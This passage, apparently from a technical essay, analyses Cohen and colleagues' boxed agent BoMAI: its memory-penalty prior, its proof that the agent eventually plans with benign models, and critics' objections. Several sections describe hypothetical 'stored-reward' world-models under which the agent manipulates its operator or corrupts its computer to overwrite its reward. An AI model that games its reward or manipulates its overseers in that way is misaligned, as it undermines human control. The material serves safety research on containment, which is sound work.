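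The heads on the action, noise and output tapes move only to the right, so a machine can't reread an earlier action, random bit or output. Anything it will need later in the episode must be stored on the bounded tape, in the machine's state, or in the one cell under the stationary head of the unbounded tape.

Suppose the operator hears bad news at breakfast and then starts an episode. Before the episode, the true model simulates the city, the breakfast and the walk to the room on the unbounded tape. It then copies the contents of the room, including the operator's mood, onto the bounded tape. During the episode it simulates only the room, and the simulated city stays paused at the moment the door closed. After the last reward, the model runs the city forward by the length of the episode, returns the operator to it, and continues until the next episode. This order doesn't change the predictions,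 because nothing passes between the room and the city while the door is shut.

The episode phase needs only finitely many cells because the room can be in only finitely many configurations. The class still needs the unbounded tape to contain the true model, because events between episodes can affect the operator in arbitrarily complicated ways.

The stored-reward model can't postpone simulating the city in this way. Its rewards depend on what happens outside after the operator leaves, and it can output rewards only during the episode phase, so it has to simulate both the room and those outside events with the bounded tape. Cohen and colleagues expect this to take more cells, and their proof assumes that it does.

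The two-phase machine also limits the use of lookup tables. Between episodes, a machine may use unlimited time and memory to compute its predictions for every possible sequence of actions in the next episode. But during the episode, the head on the unbounded tape can't move along the table to find an entry, so the table has to fit on the bounded tape. With 1,000 possible actions and ten timesteps, the table would have 10³⁰ entries.

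### The weight of a cell and of a state

In the 2020 version, a model that runs on machine number k with ℓ cells on its bounded tape has the weight

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell}) \propto \beta^{\ell}$$

Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by β. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,500. With β at 0.9, the 500 extra cells reduce the second model's weight by a factor of nearly 10²³. The weight also depends on the machine, but Cohen and colleagues did not specify how because their argument required only that the prior have finite entropy.

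The penalty applies only once, in the prior, whereas evidence accumulates. Suppose a third model uses 1,000 cells but is less accurate than a model with 1,500, typically assigning an episode's events only 0.9 times as much probability. After 500 episodes, it has lost its entire advantage. Wei Dai noticed the same feature in the version that penalizes computation time, and asked how β could make any difference in the long run if accuracy always wins. Cohen replied in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the penalty doesn't have to outweigh accuracy. When two models are equally accurate, it has to outweigh any advantage the unwanted one gets from being simpler, which is why the theorem needs β to be small enough.

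The 2020 formula has a gap, because a machine can also use its states as memory. To remember whether the operator has smiled, for example, a machine can have two copies of every state, one for "smiled" and one for "not smiled". Each further bit doubles the number of states again. With enough states, a machine could get through the episode phase with no bounded tape at all, and β would have nothing to penalize. The 2021 version therefore counts each doubling of the states as one more cell. Cohen and colleagues define

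$$\text{Space}(\nu_k^{<\ell}) = \ell + \log_2 S_k$$

where Sₖ is the number of states in machine k. A machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states has a Space of 1,010. The full weight is

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell}) \propto \frac{1}{S_k^{2}\,N_{S_k}}\;\beta^{\,\text{Space}(\nu_k^{<\ell})}$$

where N with the subscript Sₖ is the number of machines that have that many states. As in May 2019, dividing by this number shares weight among machines of the same size. The ε in the earlier formula kept the prior's entropy finite, and the charge for states now does this instead. The number of bits required to pick out one machine grows at least in proportion to S, so dividing by S² alone would leave an infinite sum. The charge for states divides the weight by a further power of S, equal to log₂(1/β), and the sum becomes finite.

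States therefore affect a machine's weight in two ways. A million states count as only about 20 cells of memory, but they also place the machine in a vast group that shares a small amount of weight. Changing β doesn't affect this second penalty, so a stronger memory penalty can favour small lookup tables early on. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and few states, while a rival has a table built into 1,024 states and needs almost no tape. If there are S to the power S machines with S states, the rival's states lower its log weight by about 10,000 bits. With β at one half, using 990 fewer cells makes up only 990 bits, and the true model has the larger weight. With β at about one in a million, the same saving makes up nearly 20,000 bits, and the rival is ahead until its table runs out.

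### What costs nothing

A machine can take any number of steps between reading an action and writing a reward, so it can save cells by recalculating a result whenever it's needed instead of storing it, even if this makes the machine billions of times slower. It can also erase and reuse cells. The exemption for random bits is no longer necessary, because a machine that keeps drawing random bits can reuse the same cells for every attempt.

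The memory penalty applies only to memory used during the episode phase. Between episodes, a machine can use any amount of time and memory without affecting its weight, so it could simulate centuries of history or the deliberations of a malign reasoner.

| Resource | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cells on the bounded work tape | Factor of β for each cell | Factor of β for each cell |
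| Machine states | No memory charge; other effect on weight unspecified | Factor of β for each doubling, plus the penalty for larger machines |
| Computing time during an episode | Free | Free |
| Computing time between episodes | Free | Free |
| Cells on the unbounded work tape | Free | Free |
| Random bits | Free to read; storing them takes cells or states | Free to read; storing them takes cells or states |

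## The proof that benign models eventually win

Cohen and colleagues derive a guarantee from the memory penalty by first proving a lemma about memory alone. They then assume that accurate non-benign models need more memory than the true model, and the theorem about benign models follows in a few lines.

### What the lemma and the theorem state

The lemma is about the MAP model:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \text{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le \text{Space}(\mu)\big]=1$$

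Here ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MAP model for episode i, μ is the true model, and π is the policy that chooses the actions. Suppose the designer will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then, by the lemma, there is a threshold such that, for every β below it and every policy, the probability is at least 99% that after some episode i₀ the MAP model never uses more memory than the true model.

The theorem has the same form, but it is about benign models and BoMAI's own policy, written πᴮ:

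$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1$$

The probability approaches 1 only as β approaches 0. For any particular β, the theorem allows some chance that BoMAI will keep returning to non-benign models forever. Lowering β reduces that chance, but running the agent for longer doesn't.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The designer first fixes the acceptable chance of failure and then β. The same β must work for every policy, because β affects the models BoMAI plans with and therefore its policy. If each policy had its own threshold, lowering β to suit one policy might produce a different policy with a lower threshold. The episode i₀ comes last in this order, so it can depend on β and on how the run goes, and the theorem puts no limit on how late it can be.

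### One rival instead of infinitely many

Infinitely many models use more memory than the true one, and any of them might overtake it by luck. In the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai worried that a low β would make BoMAI go through many more models over its lifetime, giving harmful ones more chances to win. Cohen replied that the quantifiers are ordered so that a single β works for all the possibilities at once.

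Cohen and colleagues merge all the heavier models into a single rival, ρ. Its prior weight is the sum of their prior weights, and its predictions are the weighted average of theirs. Whenever a heavier model is the MAP model, it weighs at least as much as the true model, so ρ does too. They therefore only need to limit the chance that ρ's weight reaches the true model's.

The papers also state the converse, that a lighter MAP model would still have the highest weight after the merger. This isn't always true. If a lighter model has a weight of 0.4 and two heavier ones have 0.3 each, the lighter model is the MAP model, but merging the heavier two gives a model with a weight of 0.6. This mistake doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't use the converse.

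Let R be the probability that ρ gave to the history so far, divided by the probability that the true model gave to it. R starts at 1. Suppose the true probability of a reward of 1 is 0.5, but ρ gives it 0.9. A reward of 1 multiplies R by 1.8 and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.2. Each happens half the time, so the average factor is exactly 1. The same is true of any other predictions, because for the possible outcomes x,

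$$\sum_x P_\mu(x)\,\frac{P_\rho(x)}{P_\mu(x)}=\sum_x P_\rho(x)\le 1$$

R therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and can make only fair or unfavourable bets. If the gambler had more than a 1/c chance of ever reaching c dollars, stopping there would leave them with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible with such bets. So the chance that R ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

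The posterior odds between ρ and the true model are their prior odds multiplied by R. If the true model starts with more than c times the weight of ρ, then ρ has at most a 1/c chance of catching up. As β shrinks, models that use more memory lose prior weight relative to the true model, so the designer can make c as large as they like, which proves the lemma.

Cohen and colleagues take the bound from Hutter's 2009 paper, in a form that limits the probability that R is at least c infinitely often. The gambler's argument limits the probability that R ever reaches c, so with probability at least 1 − 1/c, no heavier model is the MAP model in any episode. The lemma's "eventually" is therefore unnecessary, and any delay in the theorem comes from waiting for accurate predictions.

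An example shows why the proof adds up the weights of the heavier models. Suppose the operator's first 20 rewards are, in effect, coin tosses. About a million sequences are possible, and each is built into a different heavier model. After the 20 rewards, these models all behave like the stored-reward model. Each has only about a one-in-a-million chance of predicting the 20 rewards correctly, but one of them is certain to, and its weight relative to the true model's grows by a factor of about a million. If each started with a thousandth of the true model's weight, that model now has about a thousand times the true model's weight, and it stays that far ahead as long as its predictions match the true model's.

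We can see this problem in advance from the total weight, because the million models together started with about a thousand times the true model's weight. If β were small enough to reduce their total to a hundredth of the true model's weight, the lucky one would also end up with a hundredth of that weight.

### From less memory to benign

Cohen and colleagues need a precise definition of accuracy to connect memory with benign models. A world-model is *ε-accurate* after a given episode if its probability for any event in the rest of the infinite future differs from the true probability by at most ε, given the history so far and the policy that chooses the actions. This is a demanding standard. Suppose the operator's rewards are fair coin tosses, but a model treats them as independent tosses that each give 1 with probability 0.51. The true model assigns probability 1 to the event that half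 of the rewards will be 1 in the long run. The other model assigns that event probability 0, because it assigns probability 1 to a long-run share of 51%. It therefore never becomes ε-accurate for any ε below 1.

Under the Space Requirements Assumption, if ε is small enough, then with probability 1, at every episode, every non-benign model that is ε-accurate uses more memory than the true model. The assumption applies to relatively few models because the definition of accuracy is strict.

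The theorem combines three conditions.

| Condition | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From some episode on, the MAP model is ε-accurate | 1 | Hutter's 2009 theorem |
| Every ε-accurate non-benign model uses more memory than the true model | 1 | Space Requirements Assumption |
| From some episode on, the MAP model uses no more memory than the true model | Approaches 1 as β approaches 0 | The lemma |

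Suppose all three hold in some run, but BoMAI plans with non-benign models infinitely often. Some of those occasions come late enough that the MAP model is both ε-accurate and no heavier than the true model. But the assumption implies that an ε-accurate, non-benign model is heavier than the true model, which is a contradiction. The MAP model must therefore be benign from some episode on. The theorem's probability is at least as high as the lemma's, because the other two conditions hold with probability 1.

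Neither the accuracy result nor the assumption involves β, so the designer can make β as small as necessary without affecting them directly. But the accuracy result doesn't give a time by which it will hold. Wei Dai asked in the 2019 thread whether there was a concrete bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign. Cohen pointed to an appendix as the closest thing to a discussion of this, and said he had not yet thought it through very carefully.

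### How small β has to be

The papers don't calculate a value for β. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their formulas.

In the 2020 prior, suppose the true model's program has weight p and needs L cells, so the model's weight is proportional to pβᴸ. The heavier models consist of every program with L + 1 cells, every program with L + 2 cells, and so on. The weights of the programs sum to 1, so the heavier models have a total weight of βᴸ⁺¹ + βᴸ⁺² + …, which equals βᴸ⁺¹/(1 − β). The true model's weight relative to all of them is

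$$\frac{p\,\beta^{L}}{\beta^{L+1}/(1-\beta)}=\frac{p\,(1-\beta)}{\beta}$$

L cancels out, so the required β depends only on the weight of the true model's program, not on how much memory the model needs. If the tolerated chance of failure is 1%, this ratio has to be at least 100. Suppose p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly the weight of a 1,000-bit program, which is probably generous for one that predicts the operator perfectly. Then β has to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷, so each extra cell reduces a model's prior weight as much as 1,007 extra bits of program length would.

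| Weight of the true program | Tolerated chance of failure | Charge per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 1,007 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | One in a million | 1,020 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 1,000,007 bits |

Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million adds only 13 bits per cell to the memory penalty. The length of the true program matters far more, and the designer doesn't know that length. Overestimating it is safe but makes the penalty harsher.

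The large memory penalty slows learning. Suppose a crude model needs a million fewer memory cells than the true model, and their programs have the same weight. The crude model then starts about a billion bits ahead. If the true model's better predictions gain one bit per episode, it needs about a billion episodes to catch up. At one episode an hour, day and night, that is about 115,000 years. Even a gain of 100 bits per episode would take more than a thousand years. BoMAI could use models of intermediate size in the meantime, but only after each extra cell had improved the predictions by a total of 1,007 bits.

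The penalty has to be this large because the assumption doesn't specify how much more memory a non-benign model needs, so the proof has to exclude every model that uses even one more cell than the true one. If accurate non-benign models always needed at least G extra cells, the proof would only have to exclude models with at least that many, and the ratio would be p(1 − β)/βᴳ. With G at 1,000, a penalty of about one bit per cell would suffice. The crude model's head start would then be about a million bits, which would take about 115 years to overcome at one episode an hour and one bit per episode.

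The 2021 prior needs a much smaller β than the 2020 one because its measure of memory can increase by a fraction of a cell. Cohen and colleagues count each doubling of a machine's states as one more cell, so adding one state to a machine with S states adds only about 1.44/S of a cell. Suppose the true model has 140 states and there are S to the power S machines with S states, so picking out one machine with 140 states takes about 998 bits. Before the memory penalty, all the machines with 141 states and the same number of cells together weigh about 2⁹⁹⁸ times as much as the true model. To reduce their combined weight to a hundredth of the true model's, the penalty for about a hundredth of a cell must be 1,005 bits, or about 98,000 bits per cell.

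The steps can be even smaller if a machine swaps cells for states. A machine with one cell fewer and 281 states uses only about 0.005 cells more than the true model, and excluding such machines requires a penalty of about 195,000 bits per cell. Each further swap halves the step and nearly doubles the required penalty, which reaches about 98 billion bits per cell after 20 swaps. The lemma is still true, because some β is always small enough, but that β is even further from any value a designer could use.

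Rounding the memory count up to a whole number of cells would largely solve this problem and reduce the penalty to about 1,020 bits per cell. But the Space Requirements Assumption would then have to hold for the rounded count, and an accurate non-benign model that needed only a fraction of a cell more than the true model could violate it.

### Whether trial and error would be enough

Christiano argued that an agent can act on a wrong model only finitely many times, because the model loses weight with each wrong prediction. He therefore doubted that a result about the infinite future needed the time penalty and the amnesia drug. His objection applies equally to the memory penalty.

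Suppose a stored-reward model starts 20 bits ahead of the true model. It predicts a 70% chance that a manipulative answer will lead someone to overwrite the reward, but the attempt always fails. After each attempt, the record shows the operator's original reward, which had a probability of 0.3 under the stored-reward model and 1 under the true model. It takes 12 failures to eliminate the 20-bit lead, so the agent could try to corrupt its computer 12 times before it learned not to.

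Cohen, who wanted to avoid such attempts, said that under his result the model's predictions about untried actions become benign "without ever being tested". The memory charge can do this because, at 1,007 bits per cell, a stored-reward model that needs just one extra cell loses any 20-bit advantage before the first episode.

The two arguments also reach different conclusions. Christiano's shows that the agent stops acting on the bad incentive, but a stored-reward model could remain the MAP model forever if no opportunity worth taking ever arose. The theorem rules this out with a probability that depends on β. Christiano considered a related danger, that a bad model might agree with the true model about the actions taken but assign lower rewards to the alternatives. He thought that testing would expose such a model if it disagreed with the true model about what the mentor does, and that it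 couldn't discourage exploration if it agreed.

Christiano remained unconvinced that the design met Cohen's stronger aim. He thought that many things similar to the memory problem could cause trouble, and that the theorem avoided them only because it concerned the infinite future. His objection partly holds even for the later versions. The memory penalty can from the start keep out models that use more memory, but an inaccurate non-benign model that uses little memory can still be the MAP model until its errors have reduced its weight enough. If those errors concern harmless matters, such as the operator's choice of words, BoMAI can discard the model safely, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

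Cohen suggested letting the mentor control the first E episodes. In the 2019 design, these episodes could cover the period in which BoMAI was still rejecting stored-reward models. They could not cover the whole period before the model became accurate, because a larger E also delayed when it became accurate about the agent's own behaviour. Cohen argued that after those episodes a model would have to be inaccurate to be harmful, so BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only when confused. He couldn't think of a plausible dangerous model for this period, but gave that little weight because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

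The papers also argue informally about the early period. The mentor could demonstrate repeatedly that opening the door early ends the rewards for that episode, and Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This would discourage plans to leave the room and collect more reward during the same episode. It wouldn't eliminate the stored-reward model, which also predicts rewards of 0 after an early opening as long as nobody changes the record. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that has to hold during this period too, when BoMAI may still be planning with non-benign models.

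### Whether any β is both safe and useful

A small β improves the guarantee but makes the agent less capable. When the penalty was still on computing time, Wei Dai suggested that with a tiny β the MAP model would simply copy random bits to its output. Cohen agreed that it would do this for a long time, but said it wasn't dangerous. As β increased, Wei Dai expected the MAP model to make predictions that were quick to compute, then ones that took longer, and at some point to become harmful. Before that point, there might be a range of β where BoMAI was safe and could also answer a question such as how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. But Wei Dai knew of no argument that this range existed, and pointed out that looking for it by trial and error would be unsafe.

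Cohen advised starting with a β so small that BoMAI was useless and then raising it. Wei Dai replied that the designer would still need to know how wide the range was to avoid overshooting it, and asked how to tell how capable BoMAI would be just before it became unsafe. The calculation above gives a value of β that is safe if the assumptions hold and the designer has not underestimated the length of the true program. It doesn't show how much larger β could be before BoMAI became unsafe, or whether BoMAI would be useful by then.

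Cohen was less worried about usefulness, because BoMAI doesn't need a perfect model to be helpful. He imagined limiting the class to models that use at most k computing steps per timestep, and treating the best approximation in that class as the truth. He suggested that the same theorems would then apply and BoMAI would become benign much sooner. He called this reasoning "shady", and added that if it failed, a BoMAI with a safe β would be useless but not dangerous.

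The proof of the lemma doesn't carry over to such a class, because the gambler's argument works only if the true model is one of the candidates. Suppose the operator's rewards are fair coin tosses, but the class contains only two models. The lighter one gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.6, and the heavier one gives it 0.4, so they are equally good approximations. Each reward of 1 multiplies the lighter model's relative weight by 1.5, and each reward of 0 divides it by 1.5. The relative weight therefore rises and falls at random, and with probability 1 it crosses every level infinitely often in both directions. However small β is, the heavier model will keep returning as the MAP model. If the lighter model starts with a lead of 1,007 bits, the heavier one would typically need several million rewards to overtake it for the first time. An exact tie may be unusual, but two models that are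 almost equally accurate can change places many times before the better one stays ahead for good.

Cohen proposed a minimum computing time for models, to make a safe BoMAI useful sooner. The designer would first set β to a safe value and collect enough observations for human-level performance to be possible. BoMAI would then ignore any model that used fewer than s steps per episode, and s would increase by a fixed factor every episode until BoMAI performed at a human level. Cohen assumed that a malign model takes at least some constant factor more time than the benign model that uses the same simulation of the world. He thought some rate of increase would then be safe, but said he needed to think about it more carefully.

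The memory version could instead set a minimum of s cells. BoMAI's class pairs every program with every length of tape, so a program that needs fewer than s cells would still be available with a tape of s cells. Every program that fits into s cells would therefore receive the same memory penalty. If s were large enough for the true model, the crude model with a million fewer cells would lose its billion-bit advantage. But if s were also large enough for an accurate stored-reward model, the penalty would no longer separate that model from the true one, however small β was. The designer would have to choose an s large enough for the true model but too small for the stored-reward model, which is possible only if the stored-reward model needs noticeably more memory.

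## Does modelling more of the world take more memory?

The proof that BoMAI eventually plans with benign models depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which nobody has proved. In symbols, Cohen and colleagues assume that if ε is small enough, then

$$P\big[\forall i\ \forall\nu:\ \nu \text{ non-benign and } d_i(\nu,\mu)\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Space}(\nu)>\text{Space}(\mu)\big]=1$$

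Here dᵢ(ν, μ) ≤ ε means the model ν is ε-accurate from episode i onwards. The true model μ can be any perfectly accurate model, so the assumption only has to hold for the one that uses the least memory.

The intuition is that an accurate model has to simulate the room, including the operator, during an episode. A model whose rewards also depend on events outside the room has to simulate those events too, which takes extra memory. The true model doesn't need this extra memory because it leaves the outside world frozen until the episode ends.

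This intuition fits the stored-reward model well. But a model counts as non-benign whenever its rewards match no permitted feature, which can happen without simulating the outside world. For example, a model might save memory by being wrong about actions that BoMAI never takes. Even models that do simulate the outside world might need much less extra memory than it seems.

### Accuracy over the whole future

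Suppose the true model uses 1,000 cells, of which 50 record the operator's mood. A rival leaves out the mood and spends 20 cells on events outside the room, so it uses 970. Without the mood, it gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.80 when the true probability is 0.81. If a model counted as accurate whenever its probability for each reward was within 0.02 of the true one, the assumption would be false, because this rival would be accurate, non-benign and smaller than the true model.

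The definition of ε-accuracy avoids this problem because it covers all future events together, so small errors about single rewards add up. For example, the two models disagree about whether more than 80.5% of the next n rewards will be 1. If the rewards are independent, their disagreement grows with n as follows.

| Number of future rewards | Largest difference in probability for any event |
|---|---|
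| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | More than 0.999 |

The difference approaches 1, so the 970-cell rival is not ε-accurate for any ε below 1. The same applies to any model that saves memory by making a small error of fixed size in every episode. An ε-accurate model can be slightly wrong about something that happens once, such as the day a new operator takes over, as long as its remaining errors add up to no more than ε.

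This strict standard doesn't weaken the proof, because Hutter's theorem guarantees that the MAP model eventually meets it. But it makes the assumption less relevant to the period before then, when the leading models still make small errors in every episode. The leading models in any practical version of BoMAI would always make such errors. The 970-cell rival would then be a serious competitor, and the memory penalty would favour it over the true model.

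### Ten agents from a leaderboard

Cohen and colleagues used OpenAI Gym to test a looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. Gym is a collection of simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, on which programmers compare reinforcement learners.

On 3 September 2019, the study selected agents from Gym's public leaderboard that scored above the median and used a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Its stand-in for memory was the number of units in the agent's widest hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). For each environment, it kept the qualifying agent whose widest hidden layer had the fewest units. Its stand-in for an environment's size was the number of variables in the environment's state. It left out environments that show the agent raw pixels, because the number of variables is a poor measure of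 their size.

| Environment | State variables, as listed | Widest hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to have wider networks. The rank correlation in this table is about 0.90, where 1 would mean that both columns rank the environments identically.

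However, two of the listed sizes are wrong. Gym's Walker2d gives the agent 17 numbers at each step, and its Ant gives 111. Correcting them lowers the rank correlation only to about 0.85, but Ant then has by far the most variables and a narrower network than two environments with 24. Ant's listed width may also be wrong, since it is exactly ten times 11 and could come from applying a rule of ten units per input to the wrong number of inputs.

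Even with perfect data, the comparison would be weak evidence about world-models, because these networks choose or evaluate actions and don't have to predict what the environment will do. A thermostat, for example, can keep a large building warm without modelling it. In most of these environments, the agent also observes nearly everything relevant at every step, so it needs to remember very little, whereas BoMAI's models have to store whatever will matter later in the episode.

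The widths also depend on programmers' habits. Three of the ten are 64, a common default. The smallest network on a leaderboard may be larger than the task requires, because nobody had to shrink these networks until they failed. If programmers routinely give larger networks to tasks with more inputs, that habit alone would produce the correlation.

Cohen and colleagues presented the data mainly to show that the assumption is testable, and said they did not claim to settle it. They next wanted a test of whether an environment takes more memory to model than another whose state space it strictly contains, but they had found no data on this.

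The two most similar tasks in the table are BipedalWalker and its Hardcore version, which uses the same walking robot but adds obstacles such as stumps and pits. The Hardcore network is four times as wide. But different programmers trained the two agents with different learning methods. An agent also can't succeed in Hardcore without dealing with the obstacles, whereas the stored-reward model's predictions about the outside world need not affect its accuracy on the actions that BoMAI takes.

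A closer test would be to train some networks to predict only a simulated room, and others to predict both the room and what a computer's memory would hold after the door opened. The experimenter would then shrink both kinds of network until their predictions of the room began to fail. The difference between the smallest working sizes would directly estimate the extra memory needed.

### The operator's own forecasts

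In the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Joe Collman doubted that the stored-reward model's extra simulation was useless in the 2019 design. His reason was that the operator, who is part of the room, spends some of the episode thinking about life outside it.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, took the objection further. The operator imagines events after the episode when deciding what to do, so it seemed that a model would need to simulate those events to predict the operator at all. Krueger acknowledged that a model could instead simulate the operator's mind in detail and find the imagined events there. But practical models would be good rather than perfect, and the outside world might be easier for them to model than the operator's idea of it.

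Cohen replied that the true model does simulate the operator's mind in detail. He accepted that a less exact model might reuse the operator's forecast when calculating the real future. But he didn't expect an operator to imagine everything that later episodes depend on, so the forecast could not fully replace a simulation of the outside world, and some of the stored-reward model's work would still be wasted.

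In the memory version, Krueger's point about practical models no longer threatens the assumption itself, because the standard of accuracy is strict. For example, an operator may expect a train that has been cancelled. A model that replaced the operator's expectations with the real timetable would keep making errors in such cases, so it would not be ε-accurate. Krueger's point still applies to the long period before models are that accurate.

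Cohen's reply, however, is much weaker in the memory version. It depended on the stored-reward model having to reuse its forecast in later episodes. There, the model needs the forecast only to calculate a reward during the episode. When the episode ends, it can discard the forecast and simulate the outside world properly on the unbounded tape.

For example, suppose BoMAI suggests that the operator run a certain program at home. The simulated operator imagines running it and expects it to change the computer's memory. The stored-reward model can use this expectation as its forecast. The true model already has to store the expectation, because the operator's brain is in the room. The stored-reward model needs only instructions for finding the forecast in the simulated brain and a little more memory to copy it. The operator may be wrong about what the program would do, but if BoMAI never makes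 such a suggestion, no observation will reveal the error.

### A large region in a small memory

A stored-reward model could also calculate the outside events itself. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations require, shows that the total memory needed can be much less than the sum of what the room and the outside world would each need.

Imagine a cube-shaped region of a billion small blocks, 1,000 along each edge. Each block is either on or off, and its value at each moment depends on the previous values of that block and the 26 around it. Storing the whole region takes a billion bits. But a program that only has to predict whether one block near the middle will be on after 10 moments could store a smaller cube of 21 × 21 × 21 blocks, or 9,261 bits, because only blocks up to 10 places away can affect the answer.

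The program can use even less memory by working backwards. To find the block's value at moment 10, it needs 27 values from moment 9, which it can calculate one at a time. Each of those requires 27 values from moment 8, and so on back to the start. At each of the 10 levels, the program stores at most 27 values and a 5-bit counter. With another 30 bits to record the current block, it needs about 350 bits.

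The program has to look up about 206 trillion starting values, many of them repeatedly. On a real computer, the memory saved wouldn't be worth the extra time, but BoMAI's current prior doesn't penalize time. The same method could count how many of the billion blocks will be on by checking them one at a time and keeping a running total. But it needs more memory as the number of moments grows, so it works best for brief simulations. After about 31 million moments, it would need as much memory as storing the region.

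In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved a much more general result. If a Turing machine with several tapes takes t steps, another machine can do the same computation with an amount of memory proportional to

$$\sqrt{t\,\log t}$$

The best earlier result, from the 1970s, was t/log t. Suppose a machine passes 1,000 times along a row of a billion cells, updating each one on every pass, which takes about a trillion steps. Ignoring constant factors, the old result gives about 25 billion cells, more than it takes to store the row, and the new one gives about 6 million.

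The proof divides the computation into blocks of b steps and each tape into stretches of b cells. During one block of steps, each head stays within two neighbouring stretches, so the outcome depends on only a few earlier outcomes, each about b symbols long. Working backwards from the final answer therefore gives a tree of dependencies about t/b levels deep. (The simulating machine finds out where the heads were by trying the possibilities.)

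Storing one outcome at every level would take about b × t/b = t cells, which saves nothing. Williams instead used a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which uses the same b cells at every level and adds only about log b cells per level. The total is about

$$b+\frac{t}{b}\log b$$

This is smallest when b is about the square root of t log t, which gives the result.

### Borrowing memory that is already full

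Cook and Mertz's procedure uses a technique related to catalytic computing, which Harry Buhrman and colleagues introduced in 2014, to reuse its cells. A catalytic computer has a small clean memory and a large one full of someone else's data. It may change that data while it works but must restore all of it by the end. The full memory helps even though the computer can't erase anything to make room.

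For example, suppose a program has to multiply x = 3 by y = 5. It has routines that can add x or y to a cell, or subtract it again. Cells A and B already hold 7 and 4, which the program must preserve. Only cell C is free, so the program has no room to store both x and y.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Add A × B to C | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Add x to A | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| Subtract A × B from C | 10 | 4 | −12 |
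| Add y to B | 10 | 9 | −12 |
| Add A × B to C | 10 | 9 | 78 |
| Subtract x from A | 7 | 9 | 78 |
| Subtract A × B from C | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Subtract y from B | 7 | 4 | 15 |

C now holds 15, and A and B have their original values. The method works whatever numbers A and B contain, because their contributions to C cancel out. x and y can themselves be products that the program calculates in the same way, using the same three cells. Each level of nesting requires only a couple of extra bits to track the program's position, but it quadruples the number of calls.

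In principle, a stored-reward model could do this by pausing the simulated room, using the cells that hold it to help calculate what will happen outside, then restoring their contents and continuing. The memory it needs is the largest amount in use at any one moment, not the sum of what the room and the outside world would need separately. The authors' intuition assumes that modelling more things takes more memory, which is not a general law of computation.

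### What a machine can't look up again

All these methods save memory by repeating calculations, so they need access to the same starting information many times. In Williams's theorem, the machine can reread its input at any time, and the input doesn't count as memory. BoMAI's machines can't reread the unbounded tape this way during an episode. They have to copy whatever they need about the outside world to the bounded tape in advance, and every cell they copy counts as memory.

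This eliminates most of the savings in the billion-block example. The 350-bit program has to look up the starting values, and if those values follow no pattern, the machine needs 9,261 bits to store the relevant ones. The savings remain if a short rule such as "every third block is on" generates the values, but no short rule gives the position of everyone in a city at the moment the door closes.

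To recalculate the city from an earlier and simpler state of the world, the machine would also need a record of random events and of what BoMAI did in earlier episodes, because the city depends on both. The machine can't reread either record, so it would have to keep all this information on the bounded tape, which has a fixed length, while the history gets longer with every episode.

Randomness also interferes with borrowing memory. In the multiplication example, suppose x depends on a coin toss and is 3 when the program adds it to A but 5 when the program subtracts it. A then ends up at 5 instead of 7. If A was part of the simulated room, this error damages the model's predictions. To prevent this, the model has to store the result of the toss. It could instead store a short string of random bits and expand it with a formula into a long sequence that looks random, but the short string still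 takes up cells.

These restrictions let us calculate some of the memory a model needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that nothing in the room is random and that the room can be in 1,024 conditions, each leading to different observations or rewards. The machine has to be in a different configuration for each condition, which takes at least 10 bits. If a stored-reward model's rewards also depend on whether a technician is on duty outside, it has to distinguish 2,048 conditions, which takes at least 11 bits. The authors had this kind of extra memory in mind.

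If a technician is instead always on duty in the model, the number of conditions stays at 1,024 and the minimum stays at 10 bits. Storing information about the particular state of the outside world takes extra memory, but making rewards depend on outside events does not by itself. The model also needs memory for its calculations, but it may be able to reuse cells that the true model needs at other times.

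General theorems can't settle whether those cells would be enough. The space hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that machines with more memory can do some tasks that machines with less can't. But the tasks in its proof are artificial, and it doesn't show that predicting a room together with its surroundings requires more memory than predicting the room alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that their assumption might follow from other reasonable assumptions, but they don't identify any.

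### From thousands of cells to a fraction of one

The extra memory therefore depends on how detailed a stored-reward model is. A model that predicts exactly who will enter the building that night and what they will do to the computer needs a lot of information about the city. It might need thousands of extra cells, in which case a moderate penalty per cell would keep it from becoming the MAP model.

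A cruder model could use a fixed rule, such as a 70% chance that a persuaded operator will go home and set off something that changes the stored reward to 1. The model needs no information about the city, and the true model already keeps track of whether the operator has been persuaded. The rule itself is part of the machine's instructions, which take up states, not cells. If the machine has a million states and the rule adds 100 more, the 2021 measure of memory increases by only

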